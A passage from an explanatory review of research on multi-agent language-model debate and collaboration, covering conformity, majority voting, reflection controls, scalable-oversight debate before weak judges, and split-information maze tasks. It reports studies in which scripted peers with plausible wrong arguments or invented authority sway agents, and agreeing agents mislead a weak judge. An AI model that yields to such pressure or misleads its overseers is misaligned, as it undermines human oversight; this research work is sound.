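| 4 | 17.3 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 27.1 | 55.6 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 22.7 | 44.9 |

These gains are far larger than those Choi and colleagues found, but the opening vote was a very weak baseline. It solved fewer puzzles than the average agent, which can happen when two weaker agents make the same mistake and outvote a stronger one. Even after the debate, choosing one agent's answer at random would have beaten the vote. The procedure also made every agent work through the puzzle again, one character at a time, and the table includes no reflection control.

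When an agent belonged to a majority that was right about a character's role, it still had the right role after the discussion more than 97% of the time, whichever model it ran on. When the majority was wrong, the models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right role in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but Flash-Lite, in the standard team, did so in only 3.6%.

These rates describe single agents. In a team of three, only one agent has to switch to overturn a wrong majority of two, so teams may recover somewhat more often than the rates suggest. But a wrong majority can also be unanimous, which leaves no agent to suggest the right role. The low figure for Flash-Lite may therefore reflect both deference and a lack of teammates with the right answer.

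Wu and colleagues also estimated which conditions were associated with better final answers. The agents' initial accuracy mattered most. Puzzles that began without a clear majority ended with about 8.5 percentage points more roles correct, other things being equal, which fits the idea that majorities discourage correction. Neither a second pass through the characters nor showing agents each other's confidence made a reliable difference. Larger teams did better, but the researchers had enlarged the team by adding the strongest agent, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

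To see whether agents followed good arguments, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments from 1 to 4. Agents that acted in line with highly rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time. Most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. But a model that can solve the puzzle will probably give higher ratings to arguments for the right answer, so agents that follow those arguments will be right almost by definition.

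### Resolving a disagreement instead of defending a side

Jiang and colleagues work on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One proposal is to have two AI agents debate opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. This form of debate is stricter than the one in the experiments of Du and colleagues, because each agent must defend its first answer to the end, even if it discovers that the answer is wrong.

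In the alternative, disagreement resolution, both agents try to find the right answer. At each turn they look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and then either keep their answer or adopt their partner's. The conversation stops when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads it and gives a final answer. Jiang and colleagues borrowed the idea from Double Crux, a technique for resolving disagreements between people.

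They compared this with adversarial debate and with independent advice. In independent advice, the judge reads a long argument from each agent, but the agents never interact. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial debate | 52.2 | 46.3 |
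| Independent advice | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 |
| Stronger agent alone | 64.4 | 64.9 |

Over both pairs, disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% and adversarial debate 49.2%. Exactly one agent was right at the start, so a coin toss would have scored 50%, and the adversarial debates gave the weak judges almost no help. Independent advice scored 57.0%. GPT-4o and Claude did worse when they talked than when they gave independent advice, and about eight points worse than Claude alone. GLM and Kimi did slightly better than Kimi alone, but with 253 questions the difference is within the margin of error. With GPT-4o and Claude as the agents, disagreement resolution lost its advantage over adversarial debate when the judge was stronger.

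Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both agents settle on the wrong answer. This was the most common failure, and counting agreements would not have revealed it, because both pairs agreed in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-4o and Claude led that judge to the right answer only 38.6% of the time. In about six cases out of ten, they had agreed on a wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right one.

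The records of individual moves show how this can happen. GPT-4o switched 87% of the time when it was wrong and 86% of the time when it was right, so whether it switched had almost nothing to do with which model was right. Even so, 50.3% of its moves were from a wrong answer to a right one and 36.1% were from right to wrong, because it held a wrong answer more often before switching. It gained from switching because Claude was right more often. Kimi's switching depended more on whether its answer was correct, as it gave up wrong answers 48% of the time and right ones 27%.

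The same question applies to a more favourable result in *CRAwDAD* (2025), in which two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect. When they started with different answers, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it replaced right ones with wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 started with lower scores, conceded more readily and improved more. It may have recognised better arguments, but an agent that simply deferred to a stronger partner would also have improved.

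## Telling good persuasion from mere conformity

An evaluator can't tell from the transcript of the coat conversation whether A persuaded B, because that depends on what B would have answered at that point without A's message.

Agreement is also poor evidence of good persuasion. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that matching votes can come from several separate assessments or from one confident early mistake that spread through the group. Even when a partner clearly caused an agent to change its answer, the change may be for the worse. On a question with one right answer, an agent can switch from wrong to right, from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. A switch between wrong answers doesn't change accuracy, but in a transcript it looks just as much like successful persuasion.

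### Three runs from the same starting point

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of the 2024 model GPT-4o on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The copies first answered separately and disagreed on 1,048 questions. The researchers had complete records for 1,040 of these, which gave them 5,200 agent-question pairs.

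Each agent then answered each disputed question again in three separate runs. In the reflection run it saw only its own previous answer. In the answers-only run it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the full-reasoning run it saw their reasoning as well. The instruction to reconsider was the same in all three runs, and none of the prompts mentioned a majority or a need to agree.

If an agent changed its answer in the reflection run, Hao and colleagues attributed the change to reconsideration, whatever the agent did in the other runs. If it kept its answer there but switched to a peer's answer in the answers-only run, they classified the switch as conformity. The remaining agents kept their answers in both of those runs and switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning.

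| What the agent saw before it changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own answer | 452 | 727 | 744 | 1,923 |
| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 | 960 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 | 487 |

When it reconsidered alone, the agent changed its answer in 1,923 cases (37%). Of the 3,277 cases in which it kept its answer alone, 960 (29.3%) ended in conformity. An evaluator with only the answers-only run would have seen 2,436 changes and might have attributed all of them to the peers, although in 1,342 of those cases the agent also changed its answer alone.

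A single reflection run is an imperfect control because models are partly random. Hao and colleagues set GPT-4o to be as repeatable as possible, yet on another test, identical calls gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. Suppose an agent changes its answer at random one time in five. It will keep its answer in the reflection run but change it in the answers-only run 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). If the new answer happens to match a peer's, the change will count as conformity. Repeating the reflection run would show which agents change their answers at random. The prompt's wording also matters. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

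Each model also needs its own control. In the reflection run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own.

An agent that passes the reflection control and then adopts a peer's answer may still not be deferring to the peer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) six unattributed lines of text repeating a wrong answer. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when a prompt only asked them to double-check. Attributing each line to a numbered person lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. To claim that agents defer to colleagues, an evaluator therefore also needs to test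 them on the same text with no speaker.

### Whether a right answer was on offer

The 960 cases of conformity include 349 corrections and 295 new errors, but the rates are nearly equal. Agents corrected 349 of 1,811 wrong answers (19.3%) and gave up 295 of 1,466 right ones (20.1%), which might suggest that GPT-4o could not tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

But in 891 of those 1,811 cases, no peer had the right answer, so the agent could not have adopted it. Among the other 920, the correction rate was 37.9%, nearly twice the rate of new errors. This comparison makes conformity look too much like good persuasion, because agents with right answers had more peers who agreed with them. Three of the four peers agreed with them in 52% of cases, against 29% for the wrong agents that had a right peer, and an agent with that much support seldom switches, whether its answer is right or wrong.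 Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents with equal support, and the table gives the percentage that switched.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right to wrong, answers only | Wrong to right, answers only | Right to wrong, full reasoning | Wrong to right, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
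| 3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

Averaged over the same mix of peer support, agents that saw only their peers' answers gave up right answers 24.4% of the time and corrected wrong ones 33.1% of the time. Agents that also saw their peers' reasoning gave up right answers 32.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 40.4% of the time. In both cases, when peers had useful input, they helped more often than they harmed, by 8 to 9 percentage points.

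The adjustment does not control for how united the opposing peers were, but this cannot vary in the bottom row, where exactly one peer disagreed. Agents followed that lone dissenter three times as often when it was right (18.9%) as when it was wrong (6.3%), so they were using more than a head count. The top row is worrying because an agent that was right and had no supporters abandoned its answer in 68% of cases after seeing the others' answers and in 96% after reading their reasoning. There were only 98 such cases, but the result contrasts with the human groups that Trouche and colleagues studied, where a lone member with the right answer could win over everyone else.

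The number of peers who hold an answer still matters a great deal. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and composed the four peers' answers themselves. With no right peer, 5.6% of the agents ended up right. That share rose to 14.0% with one right peer against three that agreed on a wrong answer, 61.2% with two right peers, and 89.2% with three.

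### Why better agents produced the same vote

On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 36.9% of the time at the start, 42.2% after reflection, 44.5% after seeing its peers' answers and 45.9% after reading their reasoning. Reading the peers' reasoning led to about 190 more right answers out of 5,200 than reflection did. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions, both after reflection and after full reasoning.

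When a team decides by majority vote, an agent's switch to the right answer helps the team only if it changes the majority. If three of five agents are right and discussion persuades the other two, the agents gain two right answers but the team's answer was already right. If one of the three switches to a wrong answer instead, the loss of that single right answer can make the team wrong. Compared with reflection, full reasoning led the team to the right answer on 107 questions it had otherwise missed, and to a wrong answer on another 107 it had otherwise got right.

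Discussion with reasoning also used 57% more tokens than reflection. Both totals include the same opening answers, so the relative difference is larger in the second round alone, which used about 3.6 times as many tokens with reasoning as with reflection. Conversation could still have a modest benefit, since the margin of error is 0.6 points either way on the full test, or almost three points on the disputed questions. Without the reflection control, though, the whole rise from the opening vote of 76.2% would have seemed to come from conversation.

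### What makes an agent switch

If reasons persuaded agents in the way Chu-Carroll and Carberry had in mind, an agent would read an argument, weigh it and then decide. Batra and colleagues tested when agents decide, using teams of three copies of a small model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). They stopped an agent after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer. Among agents that went on to change their answer in the debate, the forced answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. Among agents that changed their answer in the reflection control, the match was rarer, at 22.3% for Qwen, 35.4% for Llama and 12.6% for Gemma.

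So the agent often chooses before it writes its explanation, and an evaluator who reads the transcript to learn why the agent switched may be reading a justification made up afterwards. An early choice doesn't prove that the agent copied without thinking, because a model processes an argument while reading it and could recognise a good one before it starts to write. The reflection control is also an uneven comparison here, because an agent that reconsiders alone has read nothing new that could change its answer before it starts to write.

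An agent can change its answer without losing its original reasoning. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer to questions that depend on an intermediate fact. In all four models tested, when the prompt hid an agent's earlier answer, agents that gave in still represented the fact behind that answer in their internal activity.

Batra and colleagues measured how much each part of a peer's message shifted an agent's odds of choosing the peer's answer over its own previous one. With Qwen, bare answers multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and reasoning without the final-answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, reasoning accounts for 69% of the combined influence for Qwen (1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31)) and 60% for Gemma. These shares probably overstate the effect of the arguments themselves, because an agent can usually infer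 the answer from the reasoning even when the final line is missing.

Bad reasoning also persuades agents. Hao and colleagues paired an agent with one scripted peer that gave a wrong answer, in 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed vulnerable in them. The peer gave only the answer, added a remark with no real argument (for example, that the option suits the overall direction of the question), or added a plausible but wrong argument about the question itself. The table shows how often the agent chose the wrong answer.

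| Scripted peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and empty text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models switched to the wrong answer most often when given the plausible argument. Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to switch and DeepSeek less likely. GPT-4o's rates are inflated because the prompt told every agent that its previous answer had been the right one, but in 193 of the 500 cases GPT-4o had actually given the scripted wrong answer. Some of these agents were therefore only returning to their own mistake.

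Agents also respond to how a peer is described. Batra and colleagues described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the agent chose the peer's answer by about 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the peer from an ordinary person to a professor multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Considering a source's reliability is sensible when an agent cannot check the argument, but these agents could not check the track record either, since it was only a phrase in the prompt.

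### How many independent voices are left

In experiments by Batra and colleagues, debate produced a higher share of unanimous errors than reflection did, 9.8% versus 6.6% for Qwen and 19.2% versus 11.8% for Llama. The wrong answer had usually been there at the start. When the opening majority was wrong, both Qwen and Llama agents ended unanimous on that answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection. Unanimity makes errors harder to catch. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round, and a verification vote that had corrected errors before the debate corrected none after it.

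The formula for the effective number of independent voters among three agents extends to teams of any size. Take n agents that are each right with probability p, where ρ is again the correlation between any two agents' being right. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the share of agents that are right then has the variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent agents the variance would be p(1 − p) / n. The group therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent agents:

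effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Batra and colleagues found that after twelve rounds of debate, three agents were worth about 1.05 independent voters. This means 1 + 2ρ = 3 / 1.05, so ρ, the correlation between two agents' errors, is about 0.93. If each agent is right 60% of the time, then when one is wrong, any other is also wrong about 96% of the time, compared with 40% if they were independent. Adding agents would hardly help, because the number of effective voters can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.08.

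A low number of effective voters does not prove that agents conformed. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek judged the same shares on the same dates without communicating, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. Errors can correlate without communication because agents share training data and some questions are easy or hard for all of them. Evidence of conformity therefore comes from comparing runs with and without communication. In Batra and colleagues' study, across all questions with a known answer, teams were worth 1.07 voters after three rounds of debate and 1.27 to 1.62 after three rounds of reflection.

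A low value does not prove harm either. A group that always adopted the right answer from whichever member had it would be excellent, yet it would also end up with about one effective voter. Its unanimous answer would deserve no more confidence than a single vote from an agent as accurate as the group.

### Teams of unequal strength

Conformity should do the most harm when a strong agent defers to weak ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all released in 2024 or earlier, in teams of three that debated for two rounds. The table shows the percentage of majority votes that were correct before and after debate on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (school and academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

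| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
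| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered the scores of every mixed team on CommonsenseQA and of five out of seven on MMLU, but it raised the scores of four out of seven on GSM8K, where an agent can check another agent's working. Each score has a standard error of one to four points, so many of the differences are within the margin of error. Most of the large losses were in teams of Llama and Mistral.

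Teams almost never showed strong synergy. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 74.8%, 82.6% and 93.2%, and the only team to beat it on any benchmark was two GPT agents and one Llama, which scored 1.4 points higher on GSM8K. The team of one GPT and two Mistral agents scored almost 24 points lower than GPT-4o-mini alone on MMLU.

The agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. The imbalance arises partly because an agent that starts out right on 93% of questions has few mistakes to correct. The experiment also had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone. Llama-3.1-8B can lose accuracy just by reconsidering, so its teammates may not have caused all of its switches to wrong answers.

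### What resistance costs

In scripted tests, conformity looks harmful. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when their peers were evenly divided and 62.9% when their peers were unanimously wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when their peers were evenly divided and 51.5% when their peers were unanimously right. The difference between these increases may partly reflect difficulty, since the questions a model gets wrong are harder for it, and the right answer to a hard question may not be easy to verify even when peers supply it.

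Such tests also stage a situation that is uncommon in real debates, in which an agent with the right answer has no supporters. Among the cases Hao and colleagues studied, agents that were right and steady had no supporters 7% of the time. Preventing all 960 cases of conformity would have avoided 295 errors but lost 349 corrections.

Real remedies show the same trade-off. Hao and colleagues added an instruction not to change an answer merely because others had chosen differently, and gave it to the 20% of agents most likely to conform. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they used the answer key to pick only agents that had started out right, the same instruction raised accuracy in the high-risk group by 14.6 points. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) argues more generally that a filter must be able to tell right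 answers from wrong ones to separate harmful revisions from beneficial ones.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested this on 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They define resistance as keeping a right answer when all peers agree on a wrong one, and receptivity as giving up a wrong answer when all peers agree on the right one. All five prompts that demanded an immediate answer improved one at the expense of the other. The strongest, called Reflection (unrelated to the reflection control), raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It would help a team only if agents with the right answer faced unanimously wrong peers at least about twice as often as agents with a wrong answer faced unanimously right peers. Among competent agents the second situation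 is more likely, because their majorities are usually right.

Yielding can also be reasonable, since an agent that is unsure of its answer has good reason to listen to others. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, each question many times to see how settled their answers were, then had a user suggest a different answer. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time when it had given the same answer in all 50 trials, and 29.9% when its answers had varied. However, the suggestions were wrong, and they came from a user instead of another agent.

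Only one method that Hussain and Nielbo tried improved both resistance and receptivity, and only on some questions. They let the model reason step by step after it had seen its peers' answers and before it committed to its own. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can derive the answer, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, neither changed measurably. The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing their first results, though a rater who knew nothing of the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that these models mostly got wrong, reasoning first raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10, so it worked no better there than an instruction to stand firm.

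## Testing whether agents pool information they hold separately

In the tests described so far, every agent could see the whole problem, so an agent that ignored its partner could still get the right answer. When each agent holds different facts, the agents have to talk to solve the problem, and the collaboration gap measures how well they do so.

### Splitting a problem in two

Sun and colleagues set four requirements for such a task. The first two, already mentioned with the choice of baseline, are that one agent with all the facts can solve the task and that neither half of the facts is enough alone. Third, a program must be able to check the answer, because a judge that makes random errors would make the comparison less precise. Fourth, the content must allow several equally good descriptions. If the facts could be written only one way, an agent could copy its half into a message, and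 its partner would then be in the same position as the solo agent. When a position on a map can be counted from the top or the bottom, with the row or the column first, the agents also have to make sure they mean the same cell.

A very small maze shows why this matters. S marks the start, G marks the goal, a dot marks an open cell, # marks a wall, and ? marks a cell the agent cannot see.

| Row | Whole maze | A's map | B's map |
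|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `S . #` | `S . ?` | `S ? #` |
| 2 | `# . .` | `# ? ?` | `? . .` |
| 3 | `# # G` | `# ? G` | `? # G` |

The only route goes right, down, right, then down. A can tell that the first move is right, but not how the route continues. B can tell that the route runs through the centre and the cell to its right, but not whether it enters the centre from above or from the left.

Suppose A writes that (1,2) is open and that (2,1) and (3,1) are walls. A puts the row first without saying so, and B assumes the column comes first. B now believes that the cell below the start is open and the cell to the right of it is a wall. The claim about (3,1) even seems to confirm this reading, because B's own map has a wall in the top right corner. B proposes (1,2), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3), meaning down, right, right, down. A reads this as right, down, down, right, sees no wall on that route on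 its own map, and agrees. They have agreed on the same coordinates but understand them as different routes, and both routes run into a wall. The start and the goal, (1,1) and (3,3), are the same in either notation, so they don't reveal the misunderstanding.

Two copies of Grok 3 made this mistake in one of the mazes from *The Collaboration Gap*. One wrote coordinates with the row first, while the other put the column first. When the second reported a wall at (1,2), the first accepted this "even though it appears as a path on mine", and apologised for suggesting the move. Both maps came from the same maze, so the contradiction was a sign of an error in the description, but the first agent gave up its own correct information instead of looking for the cause.

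Evaluators must not penalise agents for using an unusual but consistent notation. In both studies, a language model turns the dialogue into a list of moves, and a program then tries many combinations of origin, orientation and axis order and uses the most favourable one. This would not help A and B, whose route fails whichever number comes first.

### Solving mazes alone and in pairs

*The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on 6×6 mazes in which about 30% of the cells were walls. Each model had 100 attempts in each of three settings. In the first, a single agent saw the whole maze. In the second, a single agent received two half-hidden maps of the maze and had to merge them. In the third, two copies of the model each received one of these maps and could talk for up to 50 turns to find a route. The second setting separates the difficulty of merging the maps from the difficulty of doing so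 in conversation.

The researchers counted complete solutions and also gave partial credit:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route is eight steps and a pair ends two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

About half of the models solved nearly every maze when they could see all of it. Splitting the information across two maps reliably lowered a single agent's score for about a third of the models, but giving each map to a different agent lowered the score for virtually all of them. Many models that could merge the maps alone therefore could not do so with a second agent.

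Partial credit makes some pairs look better than they were. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 on average but completed only 1% of the mazes. Two copies of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 and completed 23%, and two copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 0.88 and completed 66%. GPT-5 pairs completed 97%, and their few recorded failures occurred because the grading software did not recognise coordinates written as "r1c2". So the gap was already close to zero for one 2025 model, at least in mazes this small. GPT-5 pairs also did almost as well in 8×8 and 10×10 mazes, where the other models tested did considerably worse than in the smaller ones.

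Differences other than communication may explain part of the drop. A solo agent could review its complete route before submitting it. A pair had to agree on one move at a time, each move took effect immediately, and stepping into a wall ended the game. The prompt also told the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged some from writing out their maps.

Strong and weak models opened their dialogues very differently. In one example, o3 listed every cell of its map with coordinates, stated that row 0 and column 0 were at the top left, and asked about specific hidden cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained some of the symbols, mentioned the two cells next to the start, and asked what its partner could see there. To test whether such differences matter, the researchers had language models label dialogues from 53 combinations of models for signs of grounding, such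 as agreeing on the start and the goal, sharing the maps and merging them. Combinations with more of these signs got further (a correlation of 0.69). Dialogues in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for those in which they explored cell by cell. Planning ahead helped only pairs that had done the grounding, as one would expect, since agents can't plan a route across cells they know nothing about. These associations remained after the researchers controlled for the strength of the models, but they don't establish that grounding or planning caused the better results.

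### Who speaks first

When two different models worked together, the score often depended on which of them opened the conversation.

| Models | Two copies of the stronger | Stronger opens | Weaker opens | Two copies of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
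| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The mixed pairs' scores have margins of error of 0.03 to 0.11, so the difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the differences for o3 and Grok 3 mini are too large to be. They probably arise because the model that replies imitates the one that opens. When GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a step to the right, o3 replied in the same style, proposing coordinates but no longer writing out its map, and the pair went on one step at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing from opening. It tends to write short messages, which were enough when its partner was a copy of itself but apparently not when its partner was Flash-Lite.

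Relay inference, a method from the same study, uses this effect. A strong model opens the dialogue with a weaker partner, and after a few turns another copy of the weaker model takes the strong model's place. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When o3 was brought in later to rescue a dialogue between two weak agents, it helped less the longer they had already talked.

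The researchers credit the clear notation in o3's opening message. They point out that o3 had seen only half of the maze when it wrote the message, so it could not simply have supplied the solution. But if o3 also listed all its visible cells, as in their example, its partner then had both halves and faced much the same task as a solo agent with two maps. An evaluator could separate these explanations by having a program write the opening message, once with only the notation and once with the cells as well.

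A model's strength alone did not determine how good a partner it was. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini opened. Two copies of Gemini scored 0.76, which is within the margin of error of the mixed pair's score. Some pairs of Claude agents got stuck confirming the previous move. Others split up to explore the maze, which the software counted as a failure although the rules did not forbid it. Grok 3 mini did well with almost every partner, and one exchange suggests why. Gemini 2.5 Flash objected to a move because of a wall at (2,2). Grok 3 mini replied that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed an open cell there, and Gemini admitted that it had misread its own map. Grok 3 had backed down at the same stage of the mix-up over (1,2).

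### Beyond mazes

Sun and colleagues built 32 tasks and tested 11 models, with 50 attempts per task and setting, because results from one kind of puzzle could be misleading. Spatial tasks are mostly mazes and route planning. Relational tasks ask about networks, for example who is descended from whom when each agent knows half of the parent-child links. In constraint tasks, the agents must satisfy a set of conditions. For example, they have to find meeting times, but each agent knows the availability of half the participants. The table shows average scores, where 1 is a perfect answer, and the average share of the solo score that pairs lost.

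| Tasks | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44.3% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 23.6% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15.3% |

The middle column is the most informative. An agent that received the two halves exactly as a pair would see them lost less than 0.05. Between 80% and 86% of the gap appeared only when the halves went to two agents. This confirms the result from the mazes on a much wider range of tasks, and the ranking of the three kinds of task was the same for all 11 models. (With a solo average of 0.748, the spatial tasks were not as easy as the design requires, so some of the failures there may have been ordinary mistakes in route finding.)

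Weaker models lost more when working in pairs. The weakest lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5 fell from 0.994 alone to 0.932 in a pair. Sun and colleagues say the loss shrinks as capability rises, without exception, but their chart appears to rank the models by the size of the loss itself. A ranking from some other test would be more convincing. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better on constraint tasks when two copies worked together than when a single copy had the whole problem.

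Sun and colleagues also paired three strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1 nano. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.869, two copies of nano scored 0.352, and the mixed pair scored 0.73. The pairs with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave similar results. Each mixed pair therefore did worse than two copies of its stronger model but better than the midpoint between the two same-model pairs. The paper's theory defines each member's individual score as its solo score, but the results table instead gives the score of two copies working together, so the table can't be used to work out how far a mixed pair fell short of the stronger model working alone.

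Speaking order mattered much less here than in the mazes. It made no difference with Claude, and with GPT-5 the pair did better when the weak model spoke first (0.756 versus 0.706). Letting the strongest model start is therefore not a reliable rule outside the tasks where researchers found that it helped.

### Four places where the conversation breaks down

To find out what goes wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed dialogues without giving it a list of possible errors. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and the themes into four stages of a conversation. Another model then judged whether the agents had completed each stage in every dialogue between two copies of a model.

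The first stage is grounding, which Sun and colleagues define more narrowly than usual. Every claim must come from something one of the agents can see or has been told. In a street-map task, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a "combined map" before its partner had sent anything it could place on a grid. Several of the walls it listed were real walls from its own map with the row and column swapped. Its partner corrected other coordinates but did not question the walls, and they ended up in the agreed route.

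In the second stage, asking, an agent requests a specific fact from the other. Two GPT-4o mini agents never did this in a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. They took turns announcing clues for seven messages and got one cell out of twelve right. In the third stage, combining, an agent writes down what both sides know before either proposes an answer. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents skipped this stage in a maze task, agreed on a single step to the right, and declared the task finished.

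In the last stage, rechecking, the partner works through the proposed answer again. In another maze, a DeepSeek agent did write out a combined map, with a wall at (3,4). A few lines later it listed (3,4) as open, routed the path through it, and ended the task in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

Two thirds of the failed dialogues lacked at least two of the stages, but 13% had all of them, so the scheme does not explain every failure. Combining and rechecking were usually missing together, since there is little to recheck if nobody has combined the facts. To check the model's labels, four human experts labelled 100 of the dialogues. Their majority label matched the model's fairly well on the first three stages and less well on rechecking.

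Labels like these cannot show that a missing stage caused the failure. Sun and colleagues therefore added an instruction for each stage to the prompt, then removed them one at a time. With all four instructions, pairs recovered 38.3% of the gap (margin of error 14.1 points).

| Stage | Instruction | Gap recovered without this instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Give the source of every claim, or mark it as assumed | 27.7% |
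| Asking | Ask your partner one specific question in your second message | 18.4% |
| Combining | List the facts from both sides before proposing an answer | 36.3% |
| Rechecking | Work through the answer again before your partner ends the task | 9.9% |

Rechecking mattered most overall, and the instruction to combine the facts added almost nothing to the other three. Rechecking seemed most important in spatial tasks, giving sources in relational tasks, and asking in constraint tasks. But this pattern is tentative because the margins of error for relational and constraint tasks run from about 20 to 38 points.

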